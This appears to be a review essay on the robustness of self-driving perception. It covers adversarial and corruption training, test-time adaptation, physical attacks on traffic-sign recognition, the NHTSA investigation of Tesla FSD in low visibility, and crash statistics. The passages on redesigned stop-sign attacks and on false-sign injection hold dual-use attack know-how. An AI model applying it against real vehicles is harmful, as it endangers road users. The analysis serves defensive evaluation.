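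The test measures whether a network can handle a more severe form of a corruption that its developer has already sampled. This is useful because a carmaker can photograph light snow more easily than a blizzard. The test provides no evidence about a corruption that G has never produced.

In another experiment, the team learned G from ten ImageNet classes and used it with MDA to train a classifier on fifty others. Accuracy in simulated fog rose from 8.7% to 24.6%, but AugMix, which had no fog generator, scored 29.1%. AugMix's reported accuracy was about 1% or less for snow, contrast and brightness. Random guessing among fifty classes would score 2%, so something probably went wrong with that baseline, and MDA's lead in those tests is little evidence that it works better.

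### Random or worst-case settings

*From Snow to Rain* compares the three methods on the same traffic signs against three baselines: standard training, AugMix and pixel-based adversarial training with a budget of 8/255. It also tests two hybrids of MAT. One starts MAT's gradient search from a random setting, and the other starts it from MRT's choice. The classifier is small, with two convolutional layers, and takes images of 32 by 32 pixels. Results are averaged over five training runs.

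In the heaviest snow, MDA, MRT and MAT all scored about 76% after training with a generator of heavy snow, while the standard and pixel-adversarial networks fell below 70%. Results in the heaviest rain varied more:

| Training | Severity of generated rain | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 57.9 |
| Adversarial on pixels | none | 54.0 |
| AugMix | none | 29.7 |
| MDA | 5 | 59.2 |
| MRT | 5 | 59.5 |
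| MAT | 5 | 62.8 |
| MDA | 2 | 66.1 |
| MAT | 2 | 70.2 |

This is another example of failure (a), since the network trained against attacks makes more errors in heavy rain than the standard one. Training on generated rain helps much more when that rain is mild. With heavy generated rain, MDA and MRT beat standard training by less than 2 points, but with mild rain, MDA's lead grows to 8 points and MAT's to 12. This is possibly because very heavy generated rain hides so much of the sign that the classifier has to learn from images in which the sign is no longer recognizable. A developer who tried only the heavy setting would have concluded that the method barely works in rain.

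The model-based methods also reduced overconfidence. In the heaviest rain, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was above 30 points for standard and pixel-adversarial training, and between 20 and 22 points for MDA, MRT and MAT with heavy generated rain. These confidences would still be far too high for a planner to rely on.

The worst-case search made no measurable difference in heavy snow. In heavy rain, MAT's lead of 4.1 points over MDA was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 7.2. The paper recommends MDA as the efficient compromise because three of its four comparisons with MAT showed no significant difference. The exception was accuracy in the worst rain, which a safety engineer would probably care about most. MRT scored almost the same as MDA in both conditions, which is expected because its search is weak.

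MAT was the slowest method to train, followed by MRT, MDA, pixel-based adversarial training and standard training. Even MDA, which runs the generator only once per image, took longer than pixel-based adversarial training with ten attack steps, presumably because the generator is much larger than the classifier. With a large driving model, the generator would account for a smaller share of the training time. None of the methods slows the classifier after training.

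### Choosing the hardest changes for a steering network

In 2021, Shen, Zheng and colleagues, in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, applied a similar idea to networks that predict a steering angle from one camera image. They use no learned generator. Their training combines nine simple changes: blur, noise, lens distortion, and shifts in red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness. For a colour channel with value v, the lighter and darker versions are

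$$v'=(1-\alpha)\,v+\alpha b \qquad\text{and}\qquad v'=(1-\alpha)\,v+\alpha a$$

where a and b are the channel's lowest and highest values and α is the severity.

Blur and colour shift have no common unit, so Shen and colleagues measure each change by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a pretrained network's internal signals on two sets of images. They then place the severity levels closer together where steering accuracy falls sharply for a small rise in FID. The undefended network was most sensitive to changes in brightness and least sensitive to blur and noise.

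Training repeats a short cycle:

1. The algorithm tests the current network at every level of each change and picks the level with the lowest accuracy.
2. It merges the nine chosen datasets with the clean one and trains the network on all of them.
3. After the last cycle, it trains on clean images alone and stops if overall accuracy starts to fall.

The algorithm chooses from a short list, so it needs no gradients and can include changes such as lens distortion, whose gradients are hard to compute. It picks one level for the whole dataset instead of the worst level for each image, so the worst case is mild.

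The table shows the average gain in accuracy over an undefended network, in percentage points, on the SullyChen dataset. Accuracy is the share of predictions within a threshold of the true steering angle, averaged over six thresholds from 1.5 to 75, so a prediction that is off by 20 still passes two of the six. The seven corruptions left out of training were motion blur, zoom blur, pixelation, JPEG compression, snow, frost and fog.

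| Training | Clean | Nine trained changes | Combinations of them | Seven left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All altered images, no selection | −0.4 | 20.0 | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| Adversarial, on feature statistics | −0.7 | 10.6 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| AugMix | −5.2 | 15.0 | 15.5 | 8.9 |
| Hardest levels | 0.9 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 9.1 |
| Hardest levels, with frequency branch | 2.1 | 23.9 | 22.1 | 13.8 |

The method in the last row also has a network branch that processes the image's spatial frequencies. On the corruptions left out of training, choosing the hardest levels gained only 1.1 points over using all the altered images, while the frequency branch added another 4.7. Most of the full method's advantage on those corruptions therefore comes from the network's design. Choosing the hardest levels helped more with combined changes, gaining almost 6 points. The adversarial baseline perturbs the statistics of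 internal features, so the study doesn't show how ordinary pixel-based adversarial training would have performed.

The paper's summary reports improvements of up to 87% on combined changes and 77% on unseen ones. Both are the best single results on a dataset from Audi, where the average gains were 62 and 33 points. On 10,000 images from Honda, the average gain on unseen corruptions was 6.7 points, compared with 6.0 for AugMix. A gain of 87 percentage points is possible only if the undefended network scored 13% or less, so the largest gains mainly reflect that network's failures.

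Shen and colleagues also report a generalisation ratio of 0.94, which is accuracy on the unseen corruptions (82.9%) divided by accuracy on the trained ones (88.4%). This ratio shows that little accuracy is lost on unfamiliar corruptions only if the two sets of images are equally hard, and they may not be. If these accuracies come from the same SullyChen tests as the gains above, the undefended network, which trained on neither set, scored about 69% on the unseen corruptions and 64% on the others, which would give it a ratio of 1.07.

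Comparing errors with and without the defence avoids this problem. On the same assumption, training cut the error by two thirds, from 35.6% to 11.6%, on the changes used in training. On the seven changes left out of training, it cut the error by 45%, from 30.9% to 17.1%. The benefit extends to other corruptions, though less than the ratio suggests. All of these tests were open-loop, so they did not measure whether the car would have stayed in its lane.

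### Repairing a view from earlier frames

A driving model has one resource that a photograph classifier lacks, which is its memory of the previous frame. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RESBev*, use it to repair bird's-eye-view features, the internal map from which a model reads off vehicles. One added module predicts the current map from the previous one and the car's own motion. A second module uses this prediction to look up matching information in the damaged current map:

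$$f^{\text{rec}}_t = f^{\text{pred}}_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{CrossAttn}\big(f^{\text{pred}}_t,\,f^{\text{corrupt}}_t\big)$$

f_t^pred is the predicted map, f_t^corrupt is the damaged map, and f_t^rec is the repaired result. CrossAttn is the lookup, and α is a learned weight between 0 and 1 that controls how much current information enters. The modules are trained to reproduce the features of the undamaged image.

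The training disturbances were two attacks (FGSM and PGD, with budgets from 1/255 to 4/255), fog, excessive brightness and lost frames. Five others appeared only in testing, including the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, which uses optimisation to search for a small perturbation. The table gives the percentage overlap (IoU) between predicted and true vehicle areas for two bird's-eye-view models.

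| Disturbance | In training | LSS | LSS with RESBev | BEVFormer | BEVFormer with RESBev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.0 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 47.0 |
| FGSM | Yes | 10.3 | 28.4 | 21.5 | 38.8 |
| PGD | Yes | 9.2 | 31.5 | 18.7 | 38.9 |
| Fog | Yes | 9.9 | 28.4 | 25.3 | 38.9 |
| Brightness | Yes | 9.8 | 28.4 | 25.7 | 38.7 |
| Lost frames | Yes | 10.7 | 28.3 | 25.9 | 38.8 |
| C&W | No | 8.8 | 30.8 | 17.6 | 39.7 |
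| Snow | No | 10.3 | 28.4 | 28.1 | 38.9 |
| Dead cameras | No | 10.1 | 28.3 | 27.5 | 39.7 |
| Noise | No | 8.6 | 28.3 | 21.6 | 39.3 |
| Darkness | No | 8.1 | 28.4 | 28.1 | 39.8 |

BEVFormer's repaired scores are slightly higher on the unseen disturbances than on the trained ones. Zhuo and colleagues take such results as a sign that the module has learned how scenes develop over time instead of memorising particular corruptions. That is plausible, but the scores also barely vary between disturbances, as expected if the repaired map came mostly from memory. Using only the prediction, without the current image, LSS scored 26.7 and BEVFormer 35.5 on the trained disturbances, each more than 90% of its score with the full method.

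The predictor relies on memory, so it can't show a pedestrian who has just stepped out from behind a van. The paper acknowledges that the predictor cannot foresee sudden events and uses the second module to find them in the current image. Average overlap is a poor test of whether this module succeeds, because most vehicles in a scene were already there a moment before. Scoring only the objects that first appear during the disturbance would be much more informative.

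One result suggests that the damaged images still contribute useful information. When every frame in a 50-step sequence was foggy and each repaired map became the input for the next prediction, the score for LSS fell only from 28.4 to 27.9. Information from the first frame is unlikely to stay useful for that long in moving traffic.

Some of the other results should be read with caution. With BEVFusion, which combines cameras and LiDAR, the repaired detector scored 72.0 in fog and 71.7 on clear images. Fog should not improve detection, so differences of this size are probably noise. The repaired LSS also scores higher under PGD than under FGSM, although PGD is the stronger attack and does more harm without the repair. This would make sense if the attacks targeted the original network without the added modules. An attack that also targeted the modules might do more damage.

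*RESBev* trains on attacks and natural faults together, so its results can't show whether training on attacks helped with snow or darkness. Testing this would require a second version trained only on fog, brightness and lost frames.

### Adapting during the drive

Test-time adaptation needs no list of corruptions and no adversary. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, adjust a planner after each frame by minimising

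$$L(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}H\big(q_i(\theta)\big)+\lambda\,\big\|\hat p(\theta)-p^{\text{obs}}\big\|^2,\qquad H(q)=-q\log q-(1-q)\log(1-q)$$

The q_i are the model's N detection probabilities. The entropy H is highest at 0.5, so the first term pushes each probability towards 0 or 1. If fog leaves the model 60% sure there is a car ahead, this term raises that probability, but if the model is 40% sure, the term lowers it and the model may stop detecting the car.

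For the second term, the method re-runs the model on the previous frame and compares the position p̂ planned for the present moment with the car's observed position p^obs. It keeps an update only if the update reduces this mismatch, and it limits how far the parameters can move from their recent average. It changes only some of the scale and offset values in the normalisation layers. According to the paper, these make up 0.11% of the parameters on average, but its own counts give about 0.01%. Each update takes 20 milliseconds on average.

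Fang and colleagues tested six planners on recorded nuScenes drives with simulated fog at the highest severity. The recovery rate is the share of the damage that adaptation undoes:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{error in fog}-\text{error after adaptation}}{\text{error in fog}-\text{error in clear images}}$$

On average, the planners reversed 57.6% of the increase in path error caused by fog but only 23.3% of the increase in collisions. The table gives path error in metres and collision rates in per cent.

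| Planner | Path error: fog | Adapted | Recovered (%) | Collisions: fog | Adapted | Recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 5.77 | 3.78 | 79.9 | 5.38 | 3.15 | 59.2 |
| UniAD | 1.03 | 1.00 | 33.3 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 33.3 |
| DistillDrive | 0.63 | 0.61 | 40.0 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 20.0 |
| SparseDrive | 0.63 | 0.62 | 21.1 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 25.0 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.62 | 0.58 | 80.0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.0 |
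| CoIRL-AD | 0.64 | 0.63 | 91.1 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 2.4 |

CoIRL-AD is the clearest example of how path error and collision rate can diverge. Fog raised its path error by only about a centimetre, and adaptation removed 91% of that. But fog also doubled its collision rate, from 0.18% to 0.36%, and adaptation removed almost none of the increase. A planned path can be very close to the human driver's on average and still hit a car that the model fails to detect. The mismatch term rewards agreement with the car's past position and doesn't account for obstacles.

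The averages also make most of the effects look larger than they are. ST-P3, the weakest planner, accounts for about 95% of the total reduction in path error. For the other five, path error fell by about 2 centimetres on average, and collision rates fell by about 0.01 percentage points. Recovery rates calculated by dividing one tiny difference by another look precise, but a few frames could change them a lot.

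Under brightness changes, the planners recovered more of the collision increase (32.2%) than of the path error (24.7%). An experiment with UniAD in heavy noise suggests that this balance depends on what the adaptation optimises. With the mismatch term alone, UniAD recovered 20.2% of the path error, but collisions became slightly more frequent. With the entropy term alone, it recovered 18.9% of the collision increase and only 1.4% of the path error. With both terms, it recovered the most on both measures (29.5% of the path error and 34.8% of the collision increase).

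The open-loop test may overstate the benefit of the mismatch term. In a recorded drive, the car's observed position reflects what a competent human driver did, so the planner receives a small correction from that driver at every step. A car driving itself would observe the result of its own plans. If it followed a bad plan accurately, the planned and observed positions would agree, and the mismatch term would provide little correction.

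Fang and colleagues ran a small closed-loop test of five driving models on ten simulated routes. Collisions occurred in 18 of 50 runs with clean images, 33 of 50 with heavy noise, and 28 of 50 with heavy noise and adaptation. All of the improvement came from three models. Where the team had tried several configurations, they reported the one with the best adapted driving score, which makes the method look better than a single fixed configuration would. The result is encouraging, but adaptation reduced the number of runs with collisions by only five, and the test did not include fog.

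### Corruptions left out of training

In principle, a learned snow generator extends the worst-case guarantee from small pixel changes to the snow it can generate, but not to other faults such as a cracked lens. Despite its title, *From Snow to Rain* reports no test of snow-trained networks in rain. Robey and colleagues reuse a generator on datasets it was not trained on, but only for the same type of corruption.

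Evidence from photographs suggests that transfer depends on how closely the new corruption resembles the trained ones. When Yin and colleagues left one corruption out of training, training on the others helped greatly if the omitted corruption was Gaussian blur but hardly at all if it was fog. The others included several kinds of blur but few corruptions that resembled fog.

This makes the unseen corruptions in the steering study more familiar than they seem. Motion blur and zoom blur resemble the Gaussian blur used in training. The formula for lightening a colour channel, applied equally to red, green and blue, is the same as the formula for uniform white fog. The networks had trained on each channel separately, so fog was roughly a new combination of familiar changes. Shen and colleagues chose their nine changes as building blocks for more complex corruptions. The approach is sensible,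 and the 45% reduction in error suggests that it works to some extent. But it can't help with faults unlike any of the building blocks, such as mud that covers half the lens.

Methods that don't depend on the type of corruption are limited instead by the information available to them. *RESBev* handles snow and darkness about as well as fog, but it needs earlier frames that are still relevant, and test-time adaptation needs some useful signal in the damaged input. Fang and colleagues also tested adaptation on a change of city, which no image filter can imitate. They trained SparseDrive only on drives in Boston and tested it in three districts of Singapore. Its collision rate was 0.01% in Boston and 0.51% in Holland Village, where adaptation lowered it to 0.47%. In One-North, adaptation lowered it from 0.45% to 0.25%, so the benefit varied widely even within one city.

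## Evidence from vehicles on the road

Researchers have tried to fool production cars with altered traffic signs, and US regulators are investigating crashes that happened in glare, fog or dust while Tesla's driver-assistance software was on. This evidence covers whole vehicles, including the tracking, braking and human supervision that tests of a single network leave out. But none of it compares the same vehicle with and without an adversarial defence, so it can't show whether the defence makes driving safer.

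### From a missed sign to a missed stop

An attack that fools a detector may have no effect on the car. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested this with three published attacks that use printed patterns to hide stop signs. They filmed full-size altered signs from 4 to 45 metres away and measured how often each of four detectors missed them. A simulated car then approached a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour, and the simulator dropped detections at the measured rates. The car also had a planner, a controller and a tracker, which remembers objects between frames.

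The attacks succeeded 5% to 71% of the time when averaged over all distances, depending on the attack and the detector, but the car never drove past the stop line. At 30 miles per hour, it needed about 15 metres to brake. One attack cut the detection rate from 80% to 38% at distances of 20 to 25 metres, but only from 100% to 90% at 15 to 20 metres. The tracker had therefore registered the sign before the car had to brake.

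The 71% figure also overstates what that attack achieved. The target detector, YOLO v2, never found an unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away, yet nearly every frame at those distances counts as a successful attack. Averaged the same way, the detector's miss rate for the unaltered sign was 66%, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned two of the attacks to work at the distances that matter for stopping. In the six combinations of attack, detector and speed where the car always stopped for an unaltered sign, the redesigned attacks made it run the stop line in about 70% of runs on average. The rate ranged from 10% in one combination to 100% in three. The failure of the earlier attacks therefore does not prove that the rest of the car offers reliable protection.

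The paper concludes that none of the earlier attacks could affect the whole vehicle, but its further tests found exceptions. When the simulated car braked more gently, one of the original stop-sign attacks caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. An older attack, which uses a pattern printed on a pedestrian's T-shirt, led to collisions in 47% of runs, and the redesigned version led to collisions in 82%. The paper gives no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so detection failures unrelated to the attack may have caused some of these collisions.

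A tracker protects the car because it forgets an object only after the detector has missed it in several frames in a row. If the detector misses each frame independently with probability q, it misses R given frames in a row with probability

$$q^R$$

With R = 6, a setting from the driving software Baidu Apollo, the probability of six misses in a row is about 5% at a miss rate of 60% and 74% at a miss rate of 95%. These figures assume that misses are independent, as they were in the simulator. Real misses probably come in runs, since a pattern or a patch of glare that hides an object in one frame will usually hide it in the next. The simulation may therefore understate how often a tracker loses a sign. For the same reason, a tracker helps when fog makes detections flicker, but much less when fog hides a car for several seconds.

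None of the detectors had an adversarial defence. Wang and colleagues name adversarial training as a possible protection but leave its effect on the whole vehicle to future research.

### Attacks on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial car in real driving conditions. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 to see how widely such results apply. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed-limit signs, and one both.

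Manufacturers don't publish their networks, so the team designed the attacks on two publicly available detectors and hoped the attacks would also fool the cars. Three attack methods, two detectors and five pairings of car and sign made 30 combinations, and the team drove each one three times. The car recognised the sign every time in 28 combinations and missed it every time in the other two. Both successful attacks used stop signs and fooled the same car, which still recognised every altered speed-limit sign.

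The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas in the original papers the same methods succeeded 51.6% of the time on average against networks they weren't designed on. Three failed drives are weak evidence about any single combination, since they are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 63%. The 84 failed drives together are much better evidence that these attacks rarely work on production cars under the conditions tested.

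Those conditions were sunny afternoons in a rooftop car park, at 5 miles per hour. At that speed, a car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 miles per hour. A hiding attack has to keep working for the whole approach, so slow tests probably favour the car. None of the drives took place in fog, so the tests also can't show whether fog weakens resistance to attack, which is failure (b).

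The team found that three of the four cars remember a sign's position until they have passed it. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and drove past the empty spot. The three cars still responded as if the sign were there. Suppose a car has m separate chances to register a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability x. The probabilities of hiding a real sign and of making the car register a false one are then

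$$P_{\text{hide}}=x^m,\qquad P_{\text{false}}=1-(1-x)^m$$

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time but creates a false one 97% of the time. A memory that protects the car against hidden signs therefore makes false signs more dangerous, since the car may brake without warning in traffic for a false stop sign. Wang and colleagues tested only attacks that hide signs on the production cars.

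The team also applied this reasoning to attacks designed with knowledge of the target network. Accounting for memory lowered one method's success rate in hiding signs from 56.8% to 6.6%, and another's from 87.1% to 45.1%. The team regards memory as a possible major reason for the low success rate on production cars. It can't be the only reason, because the one car without this memory resisted every attack, while the car that two attacks fooled had it. Another possible reason is that the manufacturers' networks differ too much from the public detectors for the attacks to carry over.

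One of the manufacturers may also have used adversarial training, but the team couldn't tell from the test because they had no access to the networks and no second version of any car for comparison.

The team counted a drive as a successful attack if the car failed to display the sign to the driver, so the tests did not measure braking or speed. The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This estimate includes all the sales of five brands, although the team tested one model from each of four brands. Staged tests like these also can't show how often anyone attacks cars on public roads.

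Remembering a sign could help in patchy fog if the car sees the sign clearly once. Memory would help much less with a pedestrian or a braking car, because the remembered position soon becomes wrong.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software copes with poor visibility. FSD is a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. It detects the road and other road users with cameras alone. When Tesla began moving away from combining cameras with radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

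NHTSA is investigating whether this warning system works. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) opened the current phase, EA26002, on 18 March 2026 and covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that the fatal crash killed a pedestrian, and describes this phase as the agency's highest level of investigation and often the last step before a recall.

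In the crashes that NHTSA has reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, with late or missing alerts. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related.

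The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it under the federal crash-reporting order seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and started developing an update to the warning system the next day. Tesla's analysis found that the update, had it been installed, might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes and would have made no difference to the other six. NHTSA is concerned about the system both as Tesla first released it and after the update.

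In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla described a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare, according to the agency's summary of the investigation's first phase, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). When the agency wrote the summary, it did not know when Tesla had released the update to the warning system or which cars had it. Bloomberg reported in Transport Topics that Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the upgraded investigation.

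On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests, due by 12 August (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The agency asked Tesla to comment on several public claims, including Tesla's statement that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Elon Musk's reply to a post about FSD's trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight, in which he said it "can operate in all conditions". A footnote on Tesla's website does state that FSD requires active supervision.

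Other requests concern evidence that would help explain the crashes:

- the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare
- how many training and test examples for the warning system contain fog, glare or airborne dust
- how often the warning system correctly detects poor visibility, misses it or gives a false alarm
- why a 2024 update changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime
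- all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us"

The agency also asks what Tesla has done to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had side effects. If Tesla made the system less sensitive to avoid false alarms, the system might also miss more real hazards.

None of the 24 requests mentions adversarial training. The crashes involve natural conditions, so they concern safety rather than security. Adversarial training might make FSD's detector better or worse in fog, but it would not directly fix a warning system that fails to recognise fog. A timely warning might do more for safety than a slightly better detector.

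The public may learn little from Tesla's answers. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that the agency's page for the investigation had 55 documents, nearly all of them either completely redacted or containing Tesla's requests for redaction. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the agency asked Tesla 21 questions in a separate inquiry about its Cybercab, and that the public version of Tesla's reply contained no information.

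In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified further deaths in federal filings that reported FSD or Tesla's other driver-assistance system, Autopilot, as engaged. These deaths can't simply be added to the investigation's total, because a system being engaged does not by itself show that visibility was poor or that perception failed.

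### Crash studies by weather and light

Larger collections of crashes allow statistical comparisons. In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) compared 548 crashes of highly automated vehicles in California with crashes of human-driven vehicles. They matched each automated vehicle's crash with five human-driven crashes at the same or a similar location, and also controlled for road type, day of the week and time of day. They estimated which circumstances were more typical of the automated vehicles' crashes.

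The table compares their estimates with the unmatched shares of crashes. An odds ratio above 1 means that, after matching, the condition was more typical of the automated vehicles' crashes.

| Condition | Share of automated vehicles' crashes (%) | Share of human-driven crashes (%) | Matched odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 3.5 | 4.9 | 5.25 (2.55–10.79) |
| Rain | 11 | 5 | 0.335 (0.195–0.577) |

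Both results reverse after matching, partly because the unmatched shares include about a thousand crashes of cars with driver assistance, which the matched analysis leaves out. Rain was much more common in those crashes. Without them, the share of automated vehicles' crashes in rain works out at about 4.5%, close to the human-driven share. The comparison in rain therefore looks neutral before matching and strongly favours automated vehicles afterwards, so the result depends heavily on how the study selected and matched crashes.

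Abdel-Aty and Ding read the dawn and dusk result as a crash risk 5.25 times that of human drivers, and suggest that sensors and cameras may adapt too slowly to changing light. But the study compares crashes with other crashes and has no mileage for either group. Let λ be the number of crashes per mile and M the number of miles, with A for automated and H for human-driven vehicles. Without matching, the odds ratio is

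$$\mathrm{OR}=\frac{\lambda_A^{\text{dusk}}/\lambda_A^{\text{other}}}{\lambda_H^{\text{dusk}}/\lambda_H^{\text{other}}}\times\frac{M_A^{\text{dusk}}/M_A^{\text{other}}}{M_H^{\text{dusk}}/M_H^{\text{other}}}$$

The first factor compares how much dusk increases the risk for each group, and the second compares how much each group drives at dusk. Even if the first factor were 5.25, automated vehicles would not necessarily crash more often than human drivers at dusk, because their risk at other times could be much lower.

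The second factor can also raise the ratio even if dusk has no effect on risk. If human drivers do 5% of their miles at dawn or dusk, automated vehicles would have to do about 22% of theirs then to produce a ratio of 5.25, which seems unlikely, but 12% would produce the lower end of the interval. Matching on time of day should reduce this problem but creates another, because the season largely determines whether it is dusk at a given place and hour. The result may therefore partly reflect the months in which the automated vehicles drove, or differences in how companies and police record light conditions.

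Some of the crashes are also weak evidence about perception. In rear-end crashes between the two groups, a human-driven vehicle hit the automated one 252 times, and an automated vehicle that is hit from behind at dusk may have perceived everything correctly. The automated vehicle hit the human-driven one 67 times, but a human was driving the automated vehicle in 72% of those crashes.

The dawn and dusk result is a good reason to test automated vehicles in low sun and fading light, but it is weak evidence about the cause. It also doesn't apply directly to FSD, since many highly automated vehicles combine cameras with LiDAR and radar.

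*Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* (He, Xia and Dai, 2025) used California crash reports to train a model that predicts crash severity, then measured how much each circumstance contributed to the predictions. The study also analysed emergency braking by driverless taxis in China and surveyed road users about risk. Adverse environments were among the risk factors across the three analyses. Because the severity analysis includes only crashes, it can't show whether bad weather makes a crash more likely.

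### Missing information in crash records

To measure the risk in fog, an analyst needs the number of crashes in fog, the miles driven in fog and the share of crashes that companies report. If N is the number of reported crashes, r the share reported and M the mileage, the crash rate is

$$\lambda_{\text{fog}}=\frac{N_{\text{fog}}}{r\,M_{\text{fog}}}$$

The crash rate in the Tesla investigation cannot be calculated because only the number of crashes is public, not the number of miles driven with FSD in poor visibility. If every crash was reported, nine crashes in 10 million such miles would be 0.9 per million miles, while nine in a billion would be 0.009. Dividing nine by 3.2 million vehicles does not give this rate either, because many owners may rarely use FSD or rarely drive in fog.

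NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by weather, so even a complete answer would not include the mileage driven in fog. To calculate that, someone would have to combine each car's location and time with weather records, which might still miss local fog or glare.

The share of crashes reported is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting in some periods. If the share of crashes a company reports rises or falls after an update, the update may appear to cause or prevent crashes even if it had no effect.

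Crash records also don't show how a driving model was trained. If one manufacturer's cars crash less in fog than another's, the reason could be adversarial training, radar, better weather data, a more cautious planner or a rule that disables the system in fog. The effects of such differences are hard to separate even within one company. In the case under investigation, Tesla changed the degradation detection, the processing of camera data and the alerts between 2024 and 2026.

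Drivers' behaviour can hide a network's failures and improvements from crash rates. Suppose a system misses a stopped car in fog once in 1,000 encounters, and the driver brakes in time in 99% of those cases, so there is one crash per 100,000 encounters. Now suppose a defence halves the misses, but drivers come to trust the system more and brake in time in only 98% of cases. The network has improved, but the crash rate is the same. Crashes can also fall without any improvement in the network, if a clearer alert prevents them.

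### Comparing a car with and without the defence

As in tests on fixed images, the two versions of the driving system should differ only in whether the developer used adversarial training. On the road, they also need the same sensors, warning thresholds and driver alerts. The developer should put equal effort into tuning both versions, since a poorly tuned baseline would make adversarial training look more effective than it is.

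Over-the-air software updates make random assignment practical. The developer could give each car one version for some weeks and then the other, in random order, so that both run with the same drivers and in the same cities and seasons. Neither the drivers nor the people who classify crashes should know which version is running. Weather measurements must also be independent of the car's own cameras, because the two versions might disagree about which miles counted as fog.

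For each condition c, the analyst would then calculate the ratio of crash rates with the defence (adv) and without it (std):

$$\mathrm{RR}_c=\frac{N_c^{\text{adv}}/M_c^{\text{adv}}}{N_c^{\text{std}}/M_c^{\text{std}}}$$

A value below 1 favours the defence. The conditions must include clear weather, because most driving happens in it and adversarial training often lowers clean performance. Suppose 1% of miles are in fog, where crashes are four times as frequent per mile as in clear weather. A defence that prevents 30% of crashes in fog but causes 2% more in clear weather would slightly increase the total number of crashes.

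Crashes are rare, so the comparison would need a very large number of miles. The table is based on an assumed rate of two crashes per million miles in fog with the standard version, equal mileage for both versions, and an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level. The assumed crash rate is close to the 2.19 police-reportable crashes per million miles that Abdel-Aty and Ding cite for Google's early self-driving cars.

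| True reduction in crashes (%) | Crashes needed, both versions | Miles in fog, both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 74 | 49 million |
| 20 | about 640 | 355 million |
| 10 | about 2,840 | 1.5 billion |

If fog accounts for 1% of driving, detecting a 20% reduction would take about 35 billion miles in total. A large consumer fleet might drive that far, but a small test fleet could not. The nine crashes in the Tesla investigation would be far too few for such a comparison, even if the agency knew which version each car had.

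Studying more frequent events would give an earlier answer. The standard and defended versions could run in the same car on the same images, with only one of them in control. Reviewers would use LiDAR or human labels to establish which vehicles and pedestrians were present. They would then count the encounters in which only the standard version found the object and those in which only the defended version did. If these counts were 40 and 70, the defended version would have a clear advantage, because a split that uneven would be unlikely by chance. Each encounter would count once, however many frames it lasted, because repeated frames of the same object are not independent tests.

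This paired test would remove differences in weather, traffic and drivers, but it would be open-loop for the version not in control. So both versions would still need closed-loop tests, first in simulation and then on a closed track.

The attack tests should also be run on a closed track, since altered signs on a public road would endanger other people. Testers could drive both versions towards altered and unaltered signs, in clear air and in artificial fog. The unaltered signs would test for failure (a) and the altered ones for failure (b).
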